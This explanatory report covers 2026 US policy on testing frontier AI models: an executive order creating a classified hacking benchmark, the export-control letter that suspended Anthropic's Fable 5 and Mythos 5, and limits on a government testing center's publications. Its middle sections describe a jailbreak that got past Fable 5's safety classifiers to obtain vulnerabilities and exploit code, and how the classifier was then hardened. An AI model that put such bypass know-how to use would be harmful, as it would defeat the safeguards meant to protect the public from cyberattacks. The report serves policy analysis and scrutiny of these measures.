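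The announcement was online for less than a week. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the link led to an error message on Monday, May 11. The link later redirected to the center's site. The Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately answer questions about the deletion. NIST's text remains available on EIN Presswire, a press release distribution service.

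The deleted web page was the government's main public statement that three of the largest AI developers had agreed to these tests, and outsiders had few other ways to hold the companies to their agreements. The deletion did not itself cancel the agreements, and Transformer's sources said in July that the center was still testing frontier models.

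## The June 2026 executive order and its classified cyber threshold

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directs security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and to decide what level of hacking ability requires special handling before release. Developers of models above that level may offer the government early access but are not required to. Only the third section deals with new models. Most of the rest concerns defending computer networks, partly through a Treasury-led clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

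### From 90 days to 30

Work on the order sped up after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, led the work, and on April 17 she and other officials met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reports that the administration considered making government approval of new models mandatory. Officials feared that later models would be even better at hacking and that someone would use them against the country. They also wanted federal agencies to have Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in their own networks.

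An early draft asked developers to give the government their most capable hacking models up to 90 days before release, according to a Politico report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump planned to sign in late May but called off the ceremony at the last minute. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and worried that it would hurt the United States in its race with China. Several technology executives had objected, as had David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, who reportedly took his objections to Trump in person.

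When the final version came out with a 30-day window, Sacks called the change a "game changer". Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) quotes his reasoning that a company can fit a 30-day review alongside its other launch preparations, so the review need not delay the launch. Sacks added that, according to lawyers who draft such orders, these are calendar days. He also said that the scheme should cover only a "meaningful step-change" in hacking ability, not every new version of a model. The order itself does not specify calendar days or limit the scheme to step-changes.

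Sacks's argument about speed was reasonable. UK AISI estimated in February that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows by about 16% in one month and 56% in three. If a company waited three months, competitors outside the scheme could overtake its model.

The 30-day window is shorter than some people wanted, and the lost time matters more for repairs than for testing. The center finished evaluating GLM-5.2 within 22 days of the model's release, so a month is long enough to run a standard set of benchmarks. But if testers find that a model can break into a common type of hospital equipment, the manufacturer has to write a patch and every hospital has to install it, which could easily take longer than a month. *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (Mondaq, 2026), a law firm's note, describes the 30 days as a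 compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions, but does not name the members of either.

### Section 3, clause by clause

Trump gave three officials 60 days, until August 1, to carry out Section 3. They were the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (acting through the Director of the National Security Agency) and the Homeland Security Secretary (acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA). They had to consult several others, including the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy at the White House, and the Commerce Secretary, acting through the Director of NIST. Consultation is NIST's only role in the section, and the order does not mention the center.

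**Clause (a)** requires the agencies to develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process to assess models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see its own model's score.

The clause then gives "such a determination" to the NSA director. This could mean setting the threshold, judging each model against it, or both. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, reads it as both. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, as appropriate, others in the Department of War. NIST advises on building the test but is not on this list, so it has no stated part in the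 decision.

The order demoted the center, which both Biden's 2024 memorandum and the AI Action Plan had given a leading role in testing. The center may still do some of the work, since the lead agencies can coordinate with others and the NSA already belongs to the center's testing task force. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the order leaves unclear who should do the technical benchmarking and with what resources. The order provides no new money.

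**Clause (b)** tells the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, developers "would be able to" do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model, under confidentiality, security and intellectual property protections, for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners"
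- work with the government to choose the trusted partners, the organizations that receive the model early

The order places the 30 days before release to trusted partners, although many news reports described them as coming before public release. It sets no minimum time between the two releases. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer five. Trump did not specify what officials should do with the model in that time. They could test it further or use it to search government systems for flaws.

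The 30-day window doesn't include the benchmarking. A model has to pass the threshold before it counts as covered, so testers need some access to it before the window opens. Sacks's claim that the review causes no delay therefore depends on developers submitting their models early.

The trusted partners are modeled on Project Glasswing, Anthropic's existing early-access program for Mythos Preview. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* notes the resemblance. On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic announced that it was expanding access from roughly 50 organizations to 200. It had chosen the original group without a framework like the order's.

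Under clause (c), Section 3 cannot be read to authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models, though Congress could still create one by law. Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have by statute, and ten days after the order the Commerce Department used one of them, export control, against Anthropic. Section 5 also prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court, so a developer or hospital that disagrees with the NSA director's assessment of a model cannot sue under the order.

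The order therefore sets a trigger and names an official to decide when a model has reached it, but it lacks the other two elements of a binding threshold, a duty for the developer and a penalty. The only enforcement is in Section 4, where Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

### One imagined model, from request to release

Suppose an American company, Alder, is developing a closed model called Heron. It plans to give Heron to 50 security firms on October 31 and release it to the public a month later.

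1. **Request.** In early September, Alder's own tests suggest that Heron exploits browser flaws better than any earlier model. Alder can ask the government whether Heron is a covered frontier model. *Alder may decline.* Section 3 gives the NSA director no power to demand the model.
2. **Benchmarking.** If Alder asks, government testers run their classified tasks on Heron. *Alder may decline to hand over a particular version.* This matters because a version that refuses hacking requests will probably score lower than one without refusals, and the order does not specify which version should count.
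3. **Designation.** In late September, the NSA director finds that Heron is above the threshold. *Alder cannot decline this.* The order provides no appeal, but the designation creates no duties either.
4. **Access.** The 30-day window can open on October 1. *Alder may decline, or offer a shorter period.* If officials discover that Heron can break into a widely used water-pump controller, they can warn Alder and the manufacturer. They cannot use Section 3 to make Alder fix the model or postpone its release.
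5. **Choosing partners.** Officials suggest replacing ten of the security firms with rural water utilities. *Alder may decline.*
6. **Release.** Alder gives Heron to its partners on October 31 and to the public in late November. It needs no approval for either. *Alder may decline any request to wait.*

Alder can therefore refuse at every stage except the designation. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Skadden, write in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) that the order does not provide for penalties, but that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources or becoming trusted partners.

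Executives also worry about being blamed later. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that they considered it risky to bypass the review, particularly if someone raised safety concerns after the release. OpenAI delayed its newest models while the administration finished the framework. A company in Alder's position might cooperate at every stage, which is why some lawyers expect voluntary rules like these to become requirements.

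### The framework of August 2026

The agencies finished the framework on time, as a White House official confirmed to reporters on August 3 without describing its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House did not release the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). On August 4, officials met privately with staff from Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI to discuss the rules.

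Most public information about the framework comes from people familiar with that meeting. According to Ramkumar's sources, it covers closed American models that show "state-of-the-art" hacking ability on performance benchmarks, which developers would voluntarily submit for testing before release. The most powerful models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably qualify, while those from Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not. The sources expected disagreements because a developer and the White House could interpret "state-of-the-art" differently.

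If these accounts are right, the standard is at least partly tied to the state of the art, so it would rise as models improve, unlike a fixed benchmark score. The drawback is that a model can fall outside the scheme without becoming less dangerous. A model with Mythos Preview's abilities would have been state of the art in April 2026 but might not qualify a year later, even if hospitals were no better protected.

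The framework also exempts open-weight models. Ramkumar describes an exemption for American models, and The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* describes one for Chinese models. CNA's *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* reports that the exemption applies to open-weight models in general. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that officials may later review exempt models if their abilities advance enough.

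The exemption has practical reasons. A Chinese company is unlikely to accept an American invitation to test its model before release, and the center can download the model afterward. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, also said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI. But a warning about an open-weight model is most useful before release, because nobody can recall the weights. An American company could release an open model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 without being asked to submit it.

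OpenAI has given the clearest public confirmation that a developer has taken part. In early September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model and that the process had been "productive". According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results or disclose who participated.

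The NSA is taking a key role in the testing program, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at an event on August 27 that the agency was talking to developers and wanted access to "all the models". He did not name any companies or confirm that a developer had given the agency an unreleased model, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026).

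Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, citing Politico, reports that by late September Cairncross's office had asked the two companies not to share their newest models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official called this "our policy with every new frontier model". The request may help explain why UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said was available only to a set of American organizations. It also suggests that government testing before release had become routine, at least for these two companies. The executive order does not mention withholding models from allies.

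On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies should monitor their models' abilities and behavior, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The accord covers hacking. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements and relies on each company to police itself.

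CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3 the companies agreed to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. These are firmer public deadlines than any known for developers under the August framework, although missing them carries no stated penalty.

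### A secret standard

The Congressional Research Service notes that the order does not define "covered frontier model", the term the whole scheme depends on. Developers cannot tell from the public documents alone whether their models qualify. In September, more than 25 organizations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports their argument that secrecy favors the biggest companies, because officials had previewed the rules to a selected group that largely left out smaller and open-source developers. The exemption for open weights makes this less of a problem for open-source developers, but a small company with a strong closed model still would not know whether its model qualifies.

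The best reason to keep the benchmark secret is that it could help attackers. A list of tasks that the NSA considers decisive would show them which techniques the agency fears most and perhaps which systems it cannot yet defend. Secrecy also keeps developers from training their models specifically for the benchmark.

Secrecy is justified for the tasks but not for the rest of the framework. The government could publish the kinds of ability that count, the steps of the review, how it handles disagreements and its criteria for choosing partners without revealing any tasks. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who had access to it and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Outsiders cannot use the center's work to fill the gap, because the center has also stopped publishing its findings,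 as the Associated Press notes in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

### One agency as standard-setter and judge

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. With no outside check, an error in the benchmark could go unnoticed. The NSA also has an interest in the outcome because it wants to use these models. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff. An agency that wants a model has a reason to designate it, since designation can lead to 30 days of access. The order calls for limits on how the government uses a model during that time, but the terms are not public.

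The NSA's defenders can argue that it probably knows more than any civilian agency about breaking into well-defended networks, the ability that public benchmarks measure worst. The director must also consult other officials, but they cannot overrule the decision.

The Federation proposes that outside experts assess the models first and that the government keep the final decision. It suggests federally funded research centers, nonprofit institutions that work mainly for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centers don't depend on AI developers for money, and they already have secure facilities and suitable staff. But they have contracts with the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, so they would be less independent of the NSA, whose work they would be checking, than of the developers. Even so, a second team repeating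 the tests would probably catch technical mistakes.

The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, which the order lacks. Early access to a strong hacking model is valuable to a security company or a bank, and without criteria a rejected applicant cannot tell whether officials judged it fairly. Publishing them would also give NIST a definite job in the scheme.

### Developers who stay out

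The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also warns that the more sensitive details about models the government collects, the more attractive its systems become to hackers.

Cairncross argues that a voluntary scheme keeps information flowing between companies and the government. He said that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and "be obsolete 48 hours after" completing the rulemaking process. Benchmarks do become obsolete quickly, which supports his point about obsolescence. But Congress could require developers to submit their models and let an agency choose the tests and update them as often as it liked, so the legal duty to take part need not become obsolete when a benchmark does.

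A stronger argument for voluntary terms is that companies may share more when they don't expect punishment. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the center less restricted versions of their models, while a company facing penalties might hand over only what the law required. Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that voluntary programs can work, "but only when they create real accountability". Her example was private reporting of software flaws to the maker, which matured once companies set up clear channels, deadlines and legal protection for those reporting. The public version of the order sets a deadline for the government's access, but none for developers to respond to testers' findings.

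Some proposals fall in between. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms police their own industry under government supervision. Rajeev Gupta, a co-founder of the cyber insurer Cowbell, made a similar suggestion because he doubted that the government could oversee frontier models alone. A House bill introduced in November would go further and require a 30-day NSA review. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, it would allow one 30-day extension, and developers could release their models if the government missed its deadline.

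## The export-control order on Anthropic's models, June 2026

Executive Order 14409 left developers free to release their models without federal approval. Ten days after President Trump signed it, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign national use its two newest models. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone. The order to Anthropic was issued under export law, which the executive order had not changed. The department lifted the controls 18 days later.

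### From release to shutdown

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both products run on the same underlying model, which the company considered better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so that vetted defenders can use more of its ability, while Fable 5 came with the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever applied. The most important of these are its classifiers, which Anthropic deliberately set to block many requests that were probably harmless.

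A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that nobody had objected. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that officials had told the company they would treat the release as the first trial of Trump's order.

On Thursday evening, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, told administration officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

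The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of Friday, June 12. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call giving the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

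The document was an is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that a named export needs a license. Such letters take effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally requires. According to Bloomberg's account of the letter, carried by the Nigerian outlet News Times (2026), Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a license, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The restriction covered citizens of allied countries, foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

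As written, the letter let Americans keep using both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it could comply immediately only by shutting everyone out. This made the order much broader in practice, but also better suited to the stated danger, because an American criminal who knew how to get past the safeguards could otherwise have kept using Fable 5.

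### How serious the bypass was

Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Nobody disputes these findings, but there is disagreement about what they proved.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, summarizes David Sacks's account of the government's case. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the bypass made a "cyber weapon" operable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the administration reluctantly imposed export controls as a last resort. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.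 A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and received no details in the first call.

Anthropic called the bypass narrow in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the technique had found a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic argued that recalling a commercial product over such a finding would "essentially halt" new releases if officials applied the same standard across the industry.

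Anthropic later published tests to support this. Three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including its own weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the single exploit. Anthropic had an interest in these results, but others can repeat the tests on the public models, and some outside experts reached a similar view. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions that ordinary defenders ask. Dozens of security practitioners also called the controls misguided, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

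These tests cover what the bypass had extracted, but officials also worried about what else it might extract. Fable 5 has the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its filters, so a way past them matters more than it would in a weaker model. Fox Business reports that officials believed the bypass gave access to the model's full hacking abilities. The Center for AI Safety newsletter *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues more cautiously that if people can easily get past the safeguards, the risks could be large enough to prompt government action in any other technology.

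Anthropic's reply depends on distinguishing three kinds of jailbreak. A minor one gets the model to do something the classifiers block only as a precaution, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behavior, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classed Amazon's technique as minor. It also reported that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. That is reasonable evidence that the classifiers were hard to defeat, though Amazon's researchers had found something within days that all those testers had missed or considered unimportant.

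There were also reports that a Chinese group had gained access to the model, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* mentions in its headline. Such access would be a much more natural reason for an export order than a jailbreak. But Anthropic does not mention the reported access in either of its public accounts, and the government based its public case on the jailbreak.

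The administration had no plans to put similar controls on other companies' models. An official told Axios that no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. The official did not say how anyone would measure whether a model had reached this informal threshold. GPT-5.5 had performed about as well as Mythos Preview on UK AISI's hacking tests in the spring, and Anthropic rated Mythos 5 only modestly above Mythos Preview. The difference in treatment could still be justified if the government had better private measurements, but it also fed suspicions that officials were punishing a company they disliked. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth encouraged those suspicions by citing the episode as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic.

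### Whether using a model is an export

Lawyers at Mayer Brown, in a note on Mondaq, identify two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The second is a rule in the Export Administration Regulations. It lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security tell a company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence" user or use in countries of concern. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited this risk in the letter, with China and Russia as examples.

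The department had previously used is-informed letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. If an American company shows controlled technical information to a foreign engineer in California, export regulations treat this as an export to the engineer's home country, known as a deemed export. The order could therefore apply to people who never left the United States.

The order applied these rules to a service, which was new. When someone in Toronto uses Fable 5, the model's weights stay on American servers, and only the questions and answers cross the border. In advisory opinions on similar cases in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had taken the position that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the provider does not transfer the underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on these opinions and that they are still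 on the department's website.

Congress also seemed to think the power was missing. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology, but the bill had not become law when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. The bill doesn't settle the question, because Congress sometimes legislates to confirm a power that an agency could already claim.

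Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considered the legal framework at least plausible and distinguished three things the department might be controlling. Of these, the model's weights fit most easily within export law because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive them, so controlling the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

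The second possibility is the model's dangerous answers. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. But most of Fable 5's answers have nothing to do with hacking, so to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that the filters were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest. That depends on the disputed facts about the bypass.

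The third is access to the running model, whatever the user asks. This seems closest to what Lutnick ordered, but it has the least support in past practice. Mayer Brown says the department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration had covered only weights, and the Trump administration declined to enforce it. Lutnick also did not identify in his letter which controlled item the models were needed to develop, produce or use.

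The order's geographic scope was also unusual, because the military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the models' reported hacking ability gave the government a factual basis for fearing foreign spies, but they knew of no precedent for using the rule to require a license for every foreigner in the world.

Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that open-weight models have so far avoided export restrictions because nobody can contain them once their developers publish them. The approach therefore also leaves a large gap, because it covers only hosted models, whose providers can still act against abuse.

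Within a week, members of Congress wrote to Lutnick in a letter dated June 18, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), describing the action as apparently "a significant new application" of export powers to AI. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could instead publish a control in a holding category that export law keeps for newly identified technologies. Developers would then know in advance which technical features make a model subject to control.

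### The customer's lawsuit

A lawsuit nearly tested the legal theory in court. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington after its developers in Canada lost access to the models it depended on. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that a company cannot win back ground lost to competitors during a suspension. Legion also argued, among other things, that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers under the statute. It asked the judge to set aside the directive and said it would also seek a preliminary order against enforcing it.

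Anthropic did not join the suit. It was negotiating with the department daily at the time and told reporters it was grateful for the administration's "ongoing partnership" in resolving the matter. A company in that position has good reasons not to sue, which may be why a customer brought the challenge.

Legion dropped its suit after the government lifted the controls (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). The case ended without a ruling on whether remote use of a model is an export, and the department can still make the same claim against another company.

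Anthropic's own lawsuits are part of a separate dispute over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. A federal judge in California found that decision unlawful in August, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). A divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon in a parallel case, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

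### How the controls came off

The department eased the order in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that certain trusted partners could use Mythos 5 without a license. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the terms. The exemption covered organizations on a list attached to the letter, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to reconsider the license requirements if circumstances changed. Fable 5 stayed under the original order.

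Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. The government could name every organization that would have it, but could not know who would use a public product. Anthropic described the approved users as American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Its foreign Glasswing partners still had to wait, even though many of the networks they defend run the same software.

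On June 30 the department lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* quotes Lutnick's explanation that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models". He wrote on social media that the government had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". No law requires federal approval for the release of a model, so the word "approve" drew attention to the extent of the department's intervention.

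Anthropic made one technical change. Working with the government, it trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the request to a less capable model, Opus 4.8. If each attempt had a 1% chance of getting through and attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic says that the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker, and repeated attempts would also be easier for its monitoring to detect. The new classifier also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

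The company also made four commitments to the government:

- **Early access.** For models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give government testers expanded access to the model and its safeguards before broad release.
- **Information.** It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test the repairs.
- **Research.** It will provide staff and computing power for joint work with the government.
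- **Standards.** It will help develop a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

Much of this continued what Anthropic had been doing since 2024, and the published text includes no penalties or deadlines. The first commitment resembles what the executive order asks developers to do voluntarily. Anthropic made it while two of its products faced a licensing order, so it was voluntary in legal form but less clearly so in practice.

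Anthropic also began drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, because governments had no agreed standard for when to act. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would probably have scored low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same things. An official who adopted the scale would therefore be accepting much of Anthropic's argument from June. It would still be more useful than no scale, especially if people outside the companies did the scoring.

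Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessment found unacceptably risky, with protections against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. The company repeated on June 12 that such a power should rest on a statute and a transparent process "grounded in technical facts". It objected to Lutnick's order because the order had neither.

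### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI also restricted access to a new model, but at the government's request. On June 26, the day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos 5, it released GPT-5.6 only to what Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* calls a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI had shown the government the model's abilities beforehand. It said it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which is a weaker claim than saying the government approved them.

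The government sent no is-informed letter this time and made no public threat of penalties. The company called the arrangement a "short-term step" and the best path to wider availability within weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. According to Axios, it also said that such reviews were not sustainable. By July, Transformer described the model as delayed and then approved.

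The order against Anthropic probably made the request harder to refuse. Two weeks earlier, a person familiar with the order had told Axios that it created a "de-facto licensing regime", because "Companies will not screw with the White House." OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to go slowly with a strong hacking model, since it already reserved some security uses of GPT-5.5 for vetted customers.

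### What the center's tests contributed

The center belongs to the department that issued the order, but its tests seem to have had little influence on the decision. Transformer reports that the center appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and that its director, Chris Fall, reportedly briefed officials or received a briefing on what the model could do. Transformer attributes the decision to a contest among people with access to the president, including Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders.

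Politico's list of officials in the discussions supports this. It included Lutnick, Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the export bureau, but nobody from the center. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, when the models were already down.

The center was more involved in the repair. Anthropic wrote on June 30 that the center's researchers had tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic wanted its customers back, so this claim would be more credible coming from the center itself. If it is accurate, the government's own testers considered the safeguards strong, even though their supposed weakness had prompted the order. Anthropic did not say when the center tested the original version, so it is unclear whether Lutnick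 could have known the testers' opinion on June 12.

Even then, a favorable test did not reopen access by itself. According to Transformer, Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring the models. The center was equally peripheral to the delay and approval of GPT-5.6. In both cases it could supply measurements, but officials elsewhere in the government decided what to ask of the companies and when to let them proceed.

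## Publication halted, White House control and bills in Congress, June to December 2026

On June 9, three days before the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models. Over the next six months the center lost another director, was renamed and came under closer White House supervision, while members of Congress tried to make its position more secure.

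### The instruction to stop publishing

The *Journal*'s story, which also ran in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, cited people familiar with the matter. They said Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was among the officials who told the center to stop publishing. The halt was meant to be temporary, while the administration carried out Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed the week before. The same people said that White House officials, while finishing the order, had told the center to take down the May announcement about testing with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

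The halt was also part of a contest over who would test models. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed for evaluations to give security more weight. Some other officials were upset with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work the center was already doing. OpenAI lobbied to preserve the center and called for it to have more money and responsibilities. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and described a "whole-of-government effort", but the statement the paper quoted did not address the halt.

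One argument for halting publication is that public scores could reveal the classified threshold. If the center published hacking scores for ten models and people then learned which of them the National Security Agency (NSA) had designated, they could roughly estimate the threshold. But AI companies publish many hacking scores, and UK AISI publishes others, so the halt protected less than it might seem to.

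The official reason also weakened over time. The agencies finished the order's voluntary testing framework by August 3, yet ABC News reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. The center still released assessments of three Chinese models after June, covering GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in September. It is not public whether officials cleared each report or whether the ban covered only American models.

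The *Journal*'s sources said the center was still evaluating models and coordinating with other agencies behind the scenes, and two people told Transformer in July that its testing and research continued as before. The center also still publishes guidance, and in October its partner Scale AI released their joint chemistry benchmark. According to FedScoop, Scale had run roughly 30 frontier models on it, and the company, rather than the center, described the results.

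### What outsiders can no longer check

On July 17, CAISI published hacking scores, with margins of error, for GLM-5.2 and three named American models. Six days later, in their written results on Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI reported that four closed models had completed the simulated corporate network "The Last Ones", and that the best had done so in six and seven of ten attempts. Because the text did not name the four models, a bank reading it would learn that such models were on sale but could not tell which companies' misuse controls to worry about.

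Outsiders must also rely on companies' accounts of what the center found. Anthropic wrote in June that the center's researchers considered its safeguards "extraordinarily strong", but there is no report from the center to check that claim against. Regular public scores would also have provided a rough check on the NSA's secret benchmark, because experts could have questioned the designation of a model that did poorly on every open test.

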